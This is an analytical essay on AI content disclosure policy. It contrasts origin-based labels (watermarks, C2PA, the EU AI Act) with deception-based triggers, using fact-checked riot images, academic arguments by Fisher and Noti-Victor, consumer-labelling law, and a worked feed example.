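# Should AI Content Disclosure Track How Content Was Made or Whether It Misleads?

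## What an AI disclosure can report: how content was made, or whether it misleads

AI content disclosure means telling people, or the software they use, that artificial intelligence helped produce a text, image, sound recording or video. AI companies hide signals in what their systems generate, publishers add visible notices, and social media platforms label users' posts. Governments have begun to require some of these disclosures. The people who write and defend the rules disagree about what disclosure is for. Some want to know how content was made, while others mainly want a warning when content might fool them and care much less about which tool produced it.

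Four pictures show the difference. In October 2026, during unrest in France, social media users shared an apparent news photograph of protesters with fireworks and Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) concluded that it was an AI fake because it had several visual glitches and contained SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. A month earlier, users had shared another picture as a photograph of a person falling from the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. That photograph was genuine, but Lead Stories' *Photo Is NOT From World Trade Center On 9/11* (2026) reported that it came from a fire in the Lahore Development Authority building in Pakistan on 9 May 2013.

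The other two examples are imaginary, and fact-checkers would have no reason to check them. In one, a teacher uses an AI image generator to make a diagram of the water cycle, and every arrow is correct. In the other, a local newspaper prints its photographer's picture of a flooded street with the correct street and date in the caption.

Any disclosure rule needs a trigger, the fact about a piece of content that makes disclosure required. An origin trigger depends on how someone made the content, for example with an AI system. A deception trigger depends on whether the content is likely to mislead or harm people, however someone made it. The two triggers can therefore require disclosure for different content.

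| Picture | Does an origin trigger apply? | Does a deception trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|
| AI image of protesters at the Eiffel Tower, shared as news | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of the Lahore fire with a false 9/11 caption | No | Yes |
| Accurate AI-drawn diagram of the water cycle | Yes | No |
| Flood photograph with a true caption | No | No |

The choice of trigger makes no difference for the fake or the flood photograph. The dispute is over the Lahore photograph, which misleads without AI, and the diagram, which AI drew but which misleads nobody.

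In *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, Lee and Summers checked several videos for the Australian news agency AAP that people were sharing as footage of the French riots. One, of migrants supposedly hanging flags on the Eiffel Tower, was AI-generated and drew more than six million views on X alone. Another was real footage of looters emptying a sports shop, but it was filmed at a Nike store in Los Angeles in 2023. A viewer who believed either video came away with a false idea of what was happening in France. A rule that required disclosure only when content was AI-generated would have covered just the Eiffel Tower video.

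The condition that triggers a disclosure duty is also separate from the wording of the notice. A law can require disclosure when content is deceptive and still ask for a notice that mentions only AI. A viewer who reads "AI-generated" under the Eiffel Tower image learns how it was made, but isn't told that the protest it shows did not take place.

### Marks, labels and who acts on them

Disclosures are either marks or labels. A mark is a machine-readable signal of origin that people do not normally see. A label is a visible notice on or beside the content. Marks carry information about provenance, the origin and editing history of content. Several parties have to act before that information reaches anyone.

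The AI provider, the company that builds the image generator or chatbot and offers it to users, can mark content as it is generated, usually with a watermark or signed metadata. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, sound or word choice that a matching detector can pick out. Signed metadata is a record that travels with the file, with a cryptographic signature that reveals later tampering. The best-known standard for such records is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the EU's code of practice encourages providers to record the AI system and its maker, the time of generation and, for altered content, the type of alteration.

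In guidelines of 20 July 2026 on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) defines a "machine-readable" mark as one that applications can easily identify, recognise and extract without human intervention. It adds that, to satisfy the law, providers must supply a means of detecting the mark as well as the mark itself. That seems right, since a watermark doesn't disclose anything if nobody can read it.

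EU law also requires deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system professionally, to label certain content they publish in a way that people can perceive without special tools. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* makes clear that a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden watermark alone. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* also separates the two roles, with one section for providers, who mark content, and another for deployers, who label it and may use an EU icon to do so.

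Many platforms ask uploaders to declare AI use through a toggle or a disclosure field. This works for honest uploaders but hardly at all for people trying to pass off a fake. Platforms can also read the marks in incoming files. Leibowicz (2024), who heads work on AI and media integrity at the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* how platforms that support C2PA can interpret the signals in a file and respond, for instance by adding a label. Labels may then be lost as users share posts, so the Commission's election guidance for very large platforms recommends that content keep its label when shared on the same service.

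Without a label, viewers usually see none of this. The Eiffel Tower image carried a SynthID watermark, but people still shared it as a photograph. People also shared an image of an elderly couple whom French rioters had supposedly stripped and robbed. In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, Summers reported that this image had a SynthID watermark too. In both cases, a journalist had to look for the watermark and publish the result in plain words. The European Commission seems to expect this division of labour, since its list of those who benefit from marking includes the media, researchers, civil society groups, regulators and platforms, as well as everyone likely to see the content.

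Every mark described so far concerns origin, and it is hard to see how a mark for deception could exist. When a provider's model generates an image, the provider can be certain where the image came from, but it can't know what caption someone will later put under it. Germani (2026) makes a related point in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, that an invisible watermark encodes only which model the content came from, not whether the content is truthful. Anyone who wants to warn people about deception therefore has to judge the content after publication and use a label.

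### Two goals for a label

Unlike a mark, a label can address either origin or deception, so its designers have to decide what it is for. *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a short MIT policy brief by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023), distinguishes two goals. A "process-based" goal is to tell viewers how content was created or edited, without taking a position on its consequences. An "impact-based" goal is to reduce the chance that content misleads or harms people, whether or not AI was used to make it. Under the second goal, the brief mentions political deepfakes, voice scams and non-consensual sexual imagery, which can harm a person even when no viewer mistakes it for real.

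The paper combines the two questions in a table much like the one above. Its misleading examples are a fully synthetic video of events that never occurred and real footage spliced out of context. Its harmless examples are a family photo from which an algorithm has removed passing strangers and a photo whose owner has only adjusted the brightness. The paper treats the goals as compatible but clearly distinct. David Rand, one of its four authors, told Eastwood in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, an article from MIT's business school, that much AI content does not mislead, that much misleading content does not come from AI, and that it is worth asking whether people are really worried about AI content or misleading content.

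The choice of goal affects a label's tone and how platforms should rank the labelled post. Wittenberg and colleagues argue that a process label, such as "AI-generated", should have a neutral tone because much of what it covers is innocent. A harm label, which warns that content is false or may mislead, is meant to put people off that content. Wittenberg and colleagues also think a platform should probably not demote a post in the feed merely because it carries a process label, but might reasonably demote one it has labelled false.

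Whether people take a label to describe how content was made or whether it misleads also depends on its wording. Epstein and Rand, who co-wrote the brief, and two colleagues surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each participant was given one of nine terms and decided whether it applied to each of 20 types of content, based on short descriptions. People connected "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with content from AI systems, misleading or not. They connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whatever the method. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" therefore changed what people took it to mean. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" did not convey either meaning well, and Chinese participants associated the word "artificial" with human work. The survey is good evidence of how people understand these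 terms but weaker evidence of how they behave, because participants read descriptions instead of scrolling past real posts.

Participants in that survey said that labels of both kinds would make them less confident that the events in a picture had happened. A platform may intend "AI-generated" as a neutral description of method, but some readers will still take it as a hint that the content is false. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues later tested process and harm labels in experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). Researchers still use the distinction. The literature review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI credits in social media feeds, sorts labels into process-based and harm-based ones.

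### Why a realistic picture is not yet a deceptive one

Whether an image misleads depends on more than its observable properties, so looking at it is not enough to apply a deception trigger. Observable properties are what a person can see, hear or read in a piece of content without knowing its history. Photorealism is one of them. Anyone can tell that the Eiffel Tower image looks like a photograph and the water-cycle diagram does not.

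The caption is the most obvious factor in whether content misleads. Changing only the caption can make the Lahore photograph deceptive or stop it from misleading. Lee and Summers describe a video of street vendors in Madrid, posted on X on 12 October 2026 with the correct location. Five days later the French protests turned into widespread riots, and soon other users were sharing the clip as proof that looters were selling stolen goods in the street. To show that this caption was false, fact-checkers needed a match with Google Street View and the date of the original post, which they could not have got from the video itself.

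Whether content misleads also depends on its audience. EU law defines a deepfake partly by whether it would "falsely appear" authentic or truthful. In judging this, the European Commission says, deployers may consider how closely the content resembles its subject, what message it conveys, where people are likely to encounter it, and what those people expect. AI-generated background scenes in a feature film are unlikely to deceive, on the Commission's reading, even if they are entirely photorealistic, because cinema audiences do not expect a documentary record. Such a scene could deceive people if it were cut from the film and posted during a real emergency.

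The amount of AI in a file is no better a guide to whether it misleads. Leibowicz discusses a fake from July 2024, in which President Biden appeared to curse about his opponents under a PBS NewsHour label, and imagines a version with a single AI-generated word. If that word were a profanity, the clip would still misrepresent Biden, though nearly everything in it would be authentic. Leibowicz suggests that lawmakers still rely on technical method as a proxy for what a manipulation means, partly to avoid giving a few platforms more power to judge content.

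Photorealism is an observable property, but an unreliable proxy for whether content misleads. A disclosure rule triggered by photorealism alone would apply to the honest picture of the flood as well as to the Eiffel Tower fake and the Lahore photograph. It would exempt the diagram, which is fine if the diagram is accurate, but it would also exempt a chart of invented vaccine deaths.

Origin also can't be observed in the content itself, although people often talk as if they could see it. In the fake Eiffel Tower video, Lee and Summers noticed that the pole at the top did not match the real one and that the people on the platform were too large. These useful clues became evidence only when the reporters compared them with genuine photographs, and a better generator might have left none. A teacher with drawing software could, in principle, produce the same water-cycle diagram as the AI tool.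 The two files would have different histories but look the same to a pupil.

People disagree about what should trigger disclosure. Some think the public should be told whenever AI made or substantially altered something, whatever its effect on them. The AI Disclosure Act of 2023, a US bill that Eastwood describes, would have required a disclaimer on any AI-generated content. Others think disclosure duties should apply to content that misleads or harms people, whether or not AI made it. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, supports at least the objection to singling out AI content. A third group would use both triggers, with hidden marks on AI output in general and visible labels mainly where people might be deceived. The EU has divided duties between providers and deployers in roughly this way.

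## The case for disclosing how content was made

Supporters of an origin trigger have to explain why the teacher's water-cycle diagram, which misleads nobody, should carry a notice about the software that drew it. Two academics have answered in unusual detail. The philosopher Sarah Fisher argues in *Something AI Should Tell You* (2024) that social media platforms should make their users label AI content, partly to protect people's beliefs and partly to protect the standing of human expression. The law professor Jacob Noti-Victor argues in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* (2025) that companies wrong their audiences when they hide that AI did the creative work in films, books, music and pictures.

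Fisher argues for labelling "synthetic content", by which she means any image, video, audio or text that generative AI produces. She acknowledges that photo editing and computer animation can produce similar-looking results. But in her view, a person editing a photograph is using a tool, whereas a generative system controls so much of the result that it becomes a candidate for co-author. Her case rests on the combined weight of several reasons, so it matters which kinds of content each reason covers.

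### Labels as an aid to true belief

Half of Fisher's case concerns knowledge and belief. She proposes that people need to be able to identify synthetic content to believe what is true and disbelieve what is false. Any of three claims would support this: synthetic content is more often inaccurate than other content, it is more convincing when inaccurate, and its errors call for different checks.

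Fisher's main point about accuracy is that nothing ties a generator's output to the world. A camera records light from what was in front of it, but an image generator needs only a prompt, and much of its appeal is that it can show things that never happened. Language models extend statistical patterns in their training data, so Fisher expects some error even from a model trained only on accurate text. She grants that developers of search engines, customer service bots and teaching tools have good reason to make the generated text reliable, and that the epistemic case for labelling such text is weaker.

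On convincingness, Fisher argues that people trust photographs because they have learned that things that look like recordings usually are. They give less credence to a drawing, which amounts to somebody's word about what happened. Older media tended to be either realistic and broadly accurate, or unrealistic and possibly inaccurate. Generators now produce what she calls "realistic fantasy", which looks like a recording but shows an event that never happened. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an imagined deepfake of Donald Trump kowtowing to Xi Jinping. Until recently, most people who thought Trump served Chinese interests could only say so, but now they can fabricate the scene.

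A skilled forger with photo-editing software can also produce realistic fantasy, and Fisher admits in a note that this argument gives equal reason to label the forger's work. She stays neutral on whether platforms should require such labels, because doctoring a picture by hand takes effort and so may cause too little harm to justify a requirement. The argument from convincingness therefore applies to pictures that look like recordings but aren't, and AI matters to it because AI makes such pictures easy to produce.

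Text has no equivalent of the camera, so Fisher argues instead that language models write very persuasively and that a label can remind readers to be on their guard. The evidence that labels do this is weak so far. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages persuaded people about equally whether they were labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or not labeled.

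Fisher's claim about distinctive errors applies mainly to text. People lie, make mistakes and bluff, and their listeners have some practice in judging a speaker's expertise and motives. A language model isn't trying to impress or deceive anyone, so looking for a motive won't expose its errors. Fisher's example is the invented citation. Early versions of ChatGPT often cited articles that did not exist, because statistical patterns can rarely supply an article's title, author and page numbers, which have to be looked up. A reader who knows that a text is synthetic can check the references first. Fisher concedes that few people know which checks to make, but she expects them to learn, much as they learned to judge one another without a theory of the mind.

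### The accuracy claim in 2026

Fisher asked others to revisit the case regularly as the technology improved, and two years of progress have considerably changed the part about text. The strongest models of late 2026 solve research-level problems in mathematics, and many chatbots search the web and link to what they find, the kind of lookup Fisher said citations needed. They still state falsehoods confidently, and some guess much more readily than others. But readers who learned to spot the errors of 2024 would now often look for the wrong ones. The label "AI-generated" also applies both to text from a capable model that has checked its sources and to text from a cheap one that has checked nothing, so it gives readers little idea of how reliable a text is.

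Fisher needs to compare AI text with what people would otherwise read in the same place. On social media, that standard is low. It is hard to defend the general claim that text from the leading models is wrong more often than the posts around it, although anyone can still ask a model for propaganda and get it.

Better models strengthen Fisher's argument for images, sound and video. A better image generator produces a more convincing picture of whatever its user requests, but a picture of a protest that never took place is false however good the generator is. So the claim about accuracy holds up well for realistic pictures and recordings of supposed events. It applies less to a realistic AI picture of a stranger drinking coffee in an advertisement, since nobody relies on the picture as evidence that this person drank this coffee.

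Fisher has another epistemic argument that doesn't depend on error rates. People could protect themselves from fakes by doubting everything, but then they would also reject accurate reports, and a politician caught on camera could dismiss the recording as AI. Labels, she argues, would let people doubt the riskiest content and keep trusting the rest. This works only if most risky content carries a label. Fisher accepts that some users will hide how their posts were made, that people can strip out watermarks, and that the public may come to trust labels more than it should. Germani thinks visible AI labels may encourage misplaced trust in unmarked content, which would benefit images like the Lahore photograph.

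### Labels and human expression

Fisher's other argument would apply even if AI content were perfectly accurate. People often care whether something came from a human mind, and she thinks they need to be able to identify synthetic content to give human expression the recognition it deserves. She replies to sceptics who see nothing special in human minds that humans are conscious and that society's institutions give them a status machines lack, "at least for now".

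Fisher begins with art. She thinks that if people learned AI had produced Picasso's *Guernica* or Jane Austen's *Emma*, they would appreciate those works differently and probably less, because part of what they admire is the thought and skill of a person living at a particular time. Philosophers dispute whether a work's origin affects its artistic value in this way. Fisher herself calls the argument weak, since appreciating a picture in the wrong way is a mild harm, and limited, since most of what people post is not art.

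Fisher puts more weight on free speech. One tradition, associated with John Stuart Mill, values free speech because open debate helps people find the truth. On that view, it should hardly matter whether an idea came from a person or a machine, and a label might even prejudice readers against a good idea. She answers that language models tend to repeat majority opinion and may grow stale as they learn from one another's output, so readers who want a wide range of ideas have a reason to know which ones came from machines.

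Another tradition values free speech out of respect for speakers as autonomous agents, who choose their own ends and what to express. On this view, the origin of a message matters directly. Suppose hundreds of accounts are calling for proportional representation in British elections. If the accounts are bots, Fisher says, the public may discount them, because bots have no vote and no claim to a say. A label keeps people from treating machine output as the views of fellow citizens. She notes that the same reasoning applies to fake accounts run by human operatives, so even this argument isn't strictly about AI.

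Fisher argues that the output is not the speech of the company that built the model or of the user who wrote the prompt. Developers do not choose the particular words, and even a detailed prompt leaves many decisions about the result to the model.

Fisher's last argument concerns speech acts, things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising and asking. When someone states the date of an election, listeners take it as information because they generally expect speakers to say what they believe. The practice survives even though some people lie. Fisher worries that it might not survive large amounts of fluent text from systems that have no beliefs to be sincere about and no stake in keeping the practice going. If readers can't tell such text from human speech, they may stop expecting sincerity from anyone, which would make it harder to tell people anything. She admits that this is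 speculative. It fits with a view that Brown reports from the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn, who hold that AI systems cannot make assertions at all, because losing credibility is not bad for them and so nobody can sanction them for saying something false.

### How much of the labelling duty survives

Fisher says the epistemic argument supports labels only on content that a reasonable audience could take to be accurate. An AI image of the former British prime minister Liz Truss in a lettuce suit needs a label because it is just about believable, but an image of a lettuce with Truss's face does not. Because platforms might find this line impossible to apply, Fisher suspects that labelling all synthetic content would be better than labelling none, even though it would spoil some jokes. This is a practical reason for a broad rule, and it doesn't show that images like the lettuce with Truss's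 face mislead anyone.

Fisher's other limit has larger consequences. She holds that when a person copies text from ChatGPT into a social media post and presents it as their own, it becomes part of that person's expression, and there is no argument for labelling it. She adds that nobody could enforce a rule requiring a label in such cases. If the user is only sharing something synthetic, she thinks the label should stay. Much of the AI text people see online has been adopted as someone's own, so the exemption would greatly narrow a general labelling duty.

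Fisher's exception for adopted text also fits poorly with the rest of her case. A false reference is just as false after someone pastes it into a post, so the argument from distinctive errors should still apply. Brown asks why posting a deepfake should not count as adopting it if pasting text does. If posting a deepfake does count, the exception could undermine Fisher's wider case for labels.

Fisher's argument about photographs suggests a reply to Brown. A person who adopts a paragraph can take responsibility for it as they would for anything they say, and readers can hold them to it. But endorsing a synthetic image doesn't turn it into a recording. Someone who posts the fake Eiffel Tower picture as their own political statement still gives viewers false evidence of a protest. On this reading, adoption answers the worry about whose speech it is but not the worry about realistic fantasy,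 so the exemption can hold for text without extending to deepfakes.

The remaining duty is to label realistic synthetic images, audio and video, and the output of automated accounts. It mostly excludes the AI-drawn diagram, since pupils treat a drawing as the teacher's word and the teacher has vouched for it. It also excludes most prose that AI has polished or drafted. The duty still depends partly on how content was made, because it would cover an honest and accurate AI reconstruction of a historical event. But it is much narrower than a rule requiring a notice on all AI content, and it covers roughly the content that people most fear will deceive them.

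Fisher also addresses her argument to platforms and does not ask for legislation, so one published objection applies to it only in part. Chomanski and Lauwaert (2025), in *Automated Propaganda*, oppose laws that require labels on AI-generated political content. They think that the threat of coordinated disinformation appears overstated, and that labels are unlikely to improve debate because whether a bot wrote a message is itself politically relevant information, which people reason about very poorly. According to Brown, they also worry that the better labels work at lowering belief in a message, the more reason officials have to search inconvenient messages for traces of AI and leave friendly ones alone. A platform's own rule avoids some of that danger, but poor reasoning would affect a label whoever ordered it.

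In *Moderating Synthetic Content*, Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) argue that platforms should apply their policies on harmful content in the same way whether or not AI produced it. This is compatible with Fisher's position on disclosure, because those policies concern which posts a platform restricts, while disclosure concerns what it tells people about the posts it leaves up.

### Preferences about how things are made

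Fisher's expressive argument rests on what people ought to recognise in human work. Consumer law offers another argument for an origin trigger, based on what buyers actually want to know. In *Preferences for Processes*, the legal scholar Kysar (2004) coined the title phrase for consumers' wishes about how goods are made. A shopper may care whether workers were safe or animals suffered even if the finished shirt or sausage is no different. US law mostly requires sellers to disclose dangers and other material facts about the product but not how or where it was made, with country of origin as the best-known exception. Kysar calls this division the process/product distinction and thinks lawmakers rely on it far too much.

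Vermont once required labels disclosing how milk was produced. In the 1990s Monsanto began selling rbST, a synthetic growth hormone that makes cows give more milk. The US Food and Drug Administration found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows and didn't require a label, but Vermont made retailers put a blue dot on products that contained, or might contain, milk from treated cows. Dairy manufacturers and food retailers sued, and in 1996 a federal appeals court sided with them in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy*. Vermont had declined to claim that the hormone was unsafe and argued only that its citizens were entitled to information that would help them buy according to their beliefs. The court held that "consumer curiosity alone" could not justify forcing companies to make even an accurate statement.

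Judge Pierre Leval dissented sharply, arguing that the majority had treated serious concerns about human health, the cows, biotechnology and the survival of small dairy farms as mere curiosity. In 2001 the same court upheld another Vermont labelling law, for products containing mercury, because the state had tied the label to protecting health and the environment. The two cases suggest that a process label has a better chance in an American court when the state can show an interest beyond consumers' wish to know.

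Kysar argues that preferences about how a product is made are more reasonable than the process/product distinction allows, and gives three accounts of them. On the instrumental account, buyers want to change how producers behave, as when someone avoids films with AI artwork to protect illustrators' jobs. Policymakers can fairly ask whether the boycott would help and whether the buyer has the facts right. On the expressive account, people get satisfaction from connecting their purchases to issues they care about. On the ethical account, buying is a moral act whatever its effects, as when someone refuses a stolen pie that tastes the same as any other. Mistakes about consequences do much less to discredit the last two kinds of preference.

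He also identifies a circularity in requiring disclosure only if sales show that people care how something was made. Without disclosure, buyers can't act on that preference, so sales can't reveal it. If no viewer can tell which title sequences came from an AI system, viewing figures don't show whether viewers mind.

Defenders of the distinction reply that people may misread process information, and that competitors or campaigners may exploit their unease. A blue dot on a milk carton can look like a hazard warning. AI labels may have a similar effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites several experiments in which people rated identical text as less accurate when a label attributed it to AI. Defenders also argue that a preference for information, however sincere, doesn't justify a legal duty to disclose unless there is a reason why that particular preference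 deserves legal support. Some diners would like to know a chef's politics, but few people think the menu should have to include them.

### Why companies hide AI authorship

Noti-Victor tries to supply that reason for art and entertainment. Noti-Victor sets aside deepfakes that pass as fact, which are plainly deceptive, and asks whether people are also deceived by fiction, music or pictures that pass as human work. The article opens with *Secret Invasion*, a Marvel television series that began in June 2023. Most viewers thought nothing of the opening credits until the director revealed that AI had generated the visuals. Some critics then called the choice unethical, at a time when Hollywood workers feared for their jobs, and others called the images lazy. Marvel responded that AI was one tool among many and that no artist had lost work.

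Studios could conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Noti-Victor adds that copyright law gives them another incentive to stay quiet. American courts and the US Copyright Office protect only works with a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the leading challenge to that rule. In 2023 the Copyright Office decided that the AI-generated images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* had no protection of their own, though the book as a whole could still have thin protection as a compilation. Applicants are supposed to disclose AI material when they register a work, and the public can search the registrations. If producers disclose the AI-made parts, they may therefore lose the power to stop others from copying them, whereas they may get away with claiming copyright in the whole work if they keep quiet.

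Noti-Victor claims that content without copyright protection essentially cannot be monetised. This is too strong, since a company can sell a film that others are free to copy. The incentive to conceal AI use also weakens as the human share of the work grows. In *Posthuman Copyright*, Blaszczyk describes the threshold for human authorship as minimal and asks whether the requirement is mere rhetoric. If a modest human contribution secures protection for the parts a person made, a studio that mixes human and AI work has less to lose by disclosing its use of AI. The incentive should be strongest for works that are almost entirely AI output. But it affects respectable companies as well as fraudsters, which is a problem for any disclosure rule that relies on producers to declare AI use honestly.

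### Why concealment might wrong an audience

Noti-Victor uses Kysar's idea to explain what audiences lose when AI use is hidden. Some people object to AI replacing human labour. Others value the authenticity of something a person made, a concern also raised in older debates about mechanical reproduction in art. Fans feel attached to a particular singer or writer and would feel cheated by an imitation of that person's voice or style. If a company hides its use of AI, none of these people can act on their concerns. They may not suspect that AI was used, because people tend to attribute the art they like to human artists, according to *Beauty Is Human* (2026). The AI works that audiences enjoy most are therefore the most likely to give a false impression of their origin.

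This argument blurs the line between the two triggers by treating origin as something people can be deceived about. The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026), a summary of the article, quotes Noti-Victor's description of undisclosed AI authorship as "a kind of deception". Whether that is right depends on what audiences assume. A novel sold under a person's name implies that a person wrote it, but a background pattern on a cereal box implies very little, so a company that doesn't disclose how it was made has hardly misled anyone. As more people come to expect AI in commercial art, silence will imply less than it did in 2023 and will be harder to call deceptive unless the seller also claims that a human made the work.

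Noti-Victor accepts that consumer preferences alone don't oblige the law to act, but gives a separate reason to take these particular preferences seriously. Noti-Victor sees art as an exchange between people, in which readers and viewers work out who they are, learn to see through other eyes and engage with politics partly by meeting another mind in the work. The article quotes the writer Jay Caspian Kang, who says people read and listen "to see the self in another self". A critic may think that an author's intentions don't affect a novel's meaning and still accept that it matters whether the author was human. Noti-Victor argues that if audiences can never know whether the author was human, they can only treat works as entertainment products.

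The conclusion is that people may enjoy AI art, and making it isn't inherently immoral, but they should be able to decide on what terms they engage with it. This gives legislators a reason for disclosure beyond curiosity, a reason Vermont lacked. The argument applies only to creative works, so it doesn't support a notice on a weather report, a product manual or the water-cycle diagram.

### Ghostwriters and assistants

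Readers have long tolerated hidden authorship, and the law does not penalise a celebrity for failing to name a ghostwriter. Why, then, should it penalise a publisher for failing to disclose the use of a chatbot? An essay on the history of ghostwriting published by USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, traces the word to a 1908 Nebraska newspaper story about an anonymous writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with her book. According to the essay, ghostwriters today are usually acknowledged, but obliquely, perhaps as a friend or consultant.

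Noti-Victor replies that ghostwriting and hidden AI authorship differ in what audiences want and in what they lose. Consumers strongly prefer human-made works and see hidden AI authorship as deceptive. A ghostwritten memoir also still has a human author, so it can remain an exchange between people even though the reader is wrong about who wrote it. This answers the general objection well, but it works less well for fans, who are attached to one particular person. Someone who buys a singer's memoir to hear from the singer loses much the same thing whether a journalist or a language model wrote it. If that loss justifies disclosing AI authorship, it also justifies naming ghostwriters.

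Another objection is that almost everyone now uses some AI, so a label would end up on everything. Noti-Victor answers that disclosure should apply when AI generates a core creative part of a work, but not when it merely helps a person create one. Noti-Victor suggests that copyright law already draws a suitable line between authorship and assistance.

That line may be harder to apply than it sounds. Fisher draws a similar one in a note, where she says that a word processor takes nothing from a poet's achievement but grammar-correction software probably does, because poetry depends so much on unconventional ways of putting words together. A copyright office would be unlikely to refuse a poem because its grammar had been corrected. So the two writers who most want people to know about AI authorship could disagree about whether the same poem needs a label. Germani goes further and objects that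 visible labels reduce complex creative processes to a misleading binary.

### What Noti-Victor would have the law do

The remedies use different triggers. A general mandate to disclose AI in creative works, which Noti-Victor regards as the most thorough option, would be an origin trigger, as would an industry scheme that tracks provenance from the moment of generation. Producers could also certify whether they used AI in each work, and those who did not would have a commercial reason to say so. Fisher also wonders in passing whether platforms may one day find it easier to label human content than synthetic content. Labels for products made without a contested method can be disputed too, as happened with milk. The Food and Drug Administration suggested that dairies advertising milk from untreated cows should add a statement that nobody had shown a significant difference, and Monsanto aggressively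 pressed the same point against producers who used such labels.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could pursue companies whose silence about AI materially misled buyers and ignore cases where nobody cared. The need to disclose would then depend on deception, and not every AI-made work would need a label. When Noti-Victor wrote, however, the agency had focused its AI cases on matters such as competition and the exploitation of personal data.

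The most original proposal uses copyright against the people who have the strongest reason to hide AI use. Courts can find "copyright misuse" when an owner claims rights over material that belongs to the public. Noti-Victor would extend this to a company that presents AI output as human work and sues others for copying it. A finding of misuse would stop the company from enforcing its rights even in the parts that humans did create, so hiding AI use could leave it worse off than disclosing it. Those who imitate a specific artist could also face damages under trademark law and the right of publicity, which protects a person's name, voice and likeness. Geddes, a law professor at Ohio State University, likewise suggests using trademark law to protect artists whose names end up on low-quality or offensive AI works. These lawsuits would make hiding AI use riskier, mainly for works valuable enough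 to sue over, but they would not directly give the public a label.

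## The case for targeting deception and harm instead

Much of the case for disclosing origin depends on the danger that people will be fooled. Critics of origin-based disclosure answer that, if this is the danger, the rules should cover only content that fools people. The Lahore photograph would then need a correction, and the water-cycle diagram would need nothing.

A viewer who wrongly believes that looters are emptying a shop in Paris is equally wrong whether the clip was AI-generated or filmed in Los Angeles in 2023. On this view, the harm is the same, so the duty to disclose should be the same too. Similarly, a town that worries about speeding sets one limit for all cars, even if electric cars accelerate faster. A rule based on origin is also easy to evade, because anyone who wants to mislead people can put a new caption on old footage. The people most likely to obey it are people like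 the teacher, who had no wish to deceive anyone.

Requiring disclosure only for AI content is like setting a speed limit only for electric cars. But if electric cars caused nearly every accident, that limit would achieve most of what a general one could. Whether AI origin is a good enough stand-in for deception likewise depends on how much AI content is deceptive and how much deception involves AI.

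### A thousand items in a feed

In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 items, AI made 200, and 20 of those mislead. Of the other 800, 40 mislead.

| | Misleading | Not misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Not AI-made | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

If every AI-made item carries a label and nothing else does, 200 items are labeled, but only 20 of them mislead. The rule is over-inclusive because it labels 180 items that mislead nobody. It is also under-inclusive because it labels only 20 of the 60 misleading items. Better detection of AI content couldn't improve either figure, since this example already assumes that every item's origin is identified correctly.

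The label is informative, because the AI-made items mislead twice as often as the rest (10% against 5%). But readers may also trust unlabelled content too much, as Germani feared. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, gives the same warning in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, where it expects fakes whose makers ignore the law to look more legitimate than they would without it.

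These proportions would shift as people change their habits. Suppose the makers of 600 honest items start using AI and the deceivers change nothing. AI now accounts for 800 items, and only 2.5% of them mislead, compared with 20% of the 200 unlabelled items. Readers who treated the label as a warning would doubt the wrong items. If instead 30 of the 40 people who mislead without AI switch to it, and nobody else does, five-sixths of the misleading items carry the label, and about 22% of labelled items mislead. The value of an origin label as a warning therefore depends on whether honest users or deceivers adopt AI faster, which will differ between, say, a stock-photo site and a feed full of riot videos.

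A deception rule applied perfectly would flag only the 60 misleading items, but nobody can apply one perfectly. If reviewers judged 90% of the misleading items and 90% of the others correctly, they would catch 54 of the 60 and wrongly flag 94 of the other 940. Just over a third of the flagged items would mislead, which still beats the origin labels on both counts. But wrongly labeling an honest item as harmful is a false accusation, which is a worse mistake than labeling the 180 harmless AI items "AI-generated", since that label is true. Reviewers would also have to examine all 1,000 items, and fact-checkers on a real platform can't come close to examining everything.

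### The Center for Data Innovation's alternative

In December 2024, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, published a full policy case against mandatory AI labels. ITIF's opposition is unsurprising, since it is friendly to the technology industry and AI companies would bear much of the cost of a mandate. In the report, Justyna Lisinska and Daniel Castro argue that labels would not solve the problems that lead politicians to propose them.

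Lisinska and Castro give copyright as one example. A picture that copies an artist's protected work infringes the artist's rights whether a person or a model drew it, and disclosing the method does not change that. Deception often doesn't need AI either, since a voice impersonator can fake a recording of a politician. Lisinska and Castro also worry that readers might distrust an accurate, well-researched report because it is labeled "AI-generated", and then trust a biased article because a person wrote it.

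They propose different remedies for different problems. Existing copyright law should protect artists against all copying. Political campaigns should have to disclose when they knowingly distribute materially deceptive media that could mislead voters or damage a candidate's reputation, however it was made. Schools and public campaigns should teach people to judge what they see online. Governments should encourage voluntary provenance records on all digital content, using standards such as C2PA, instead of requiring marks on AI output. They should also attach these records to their own publications.

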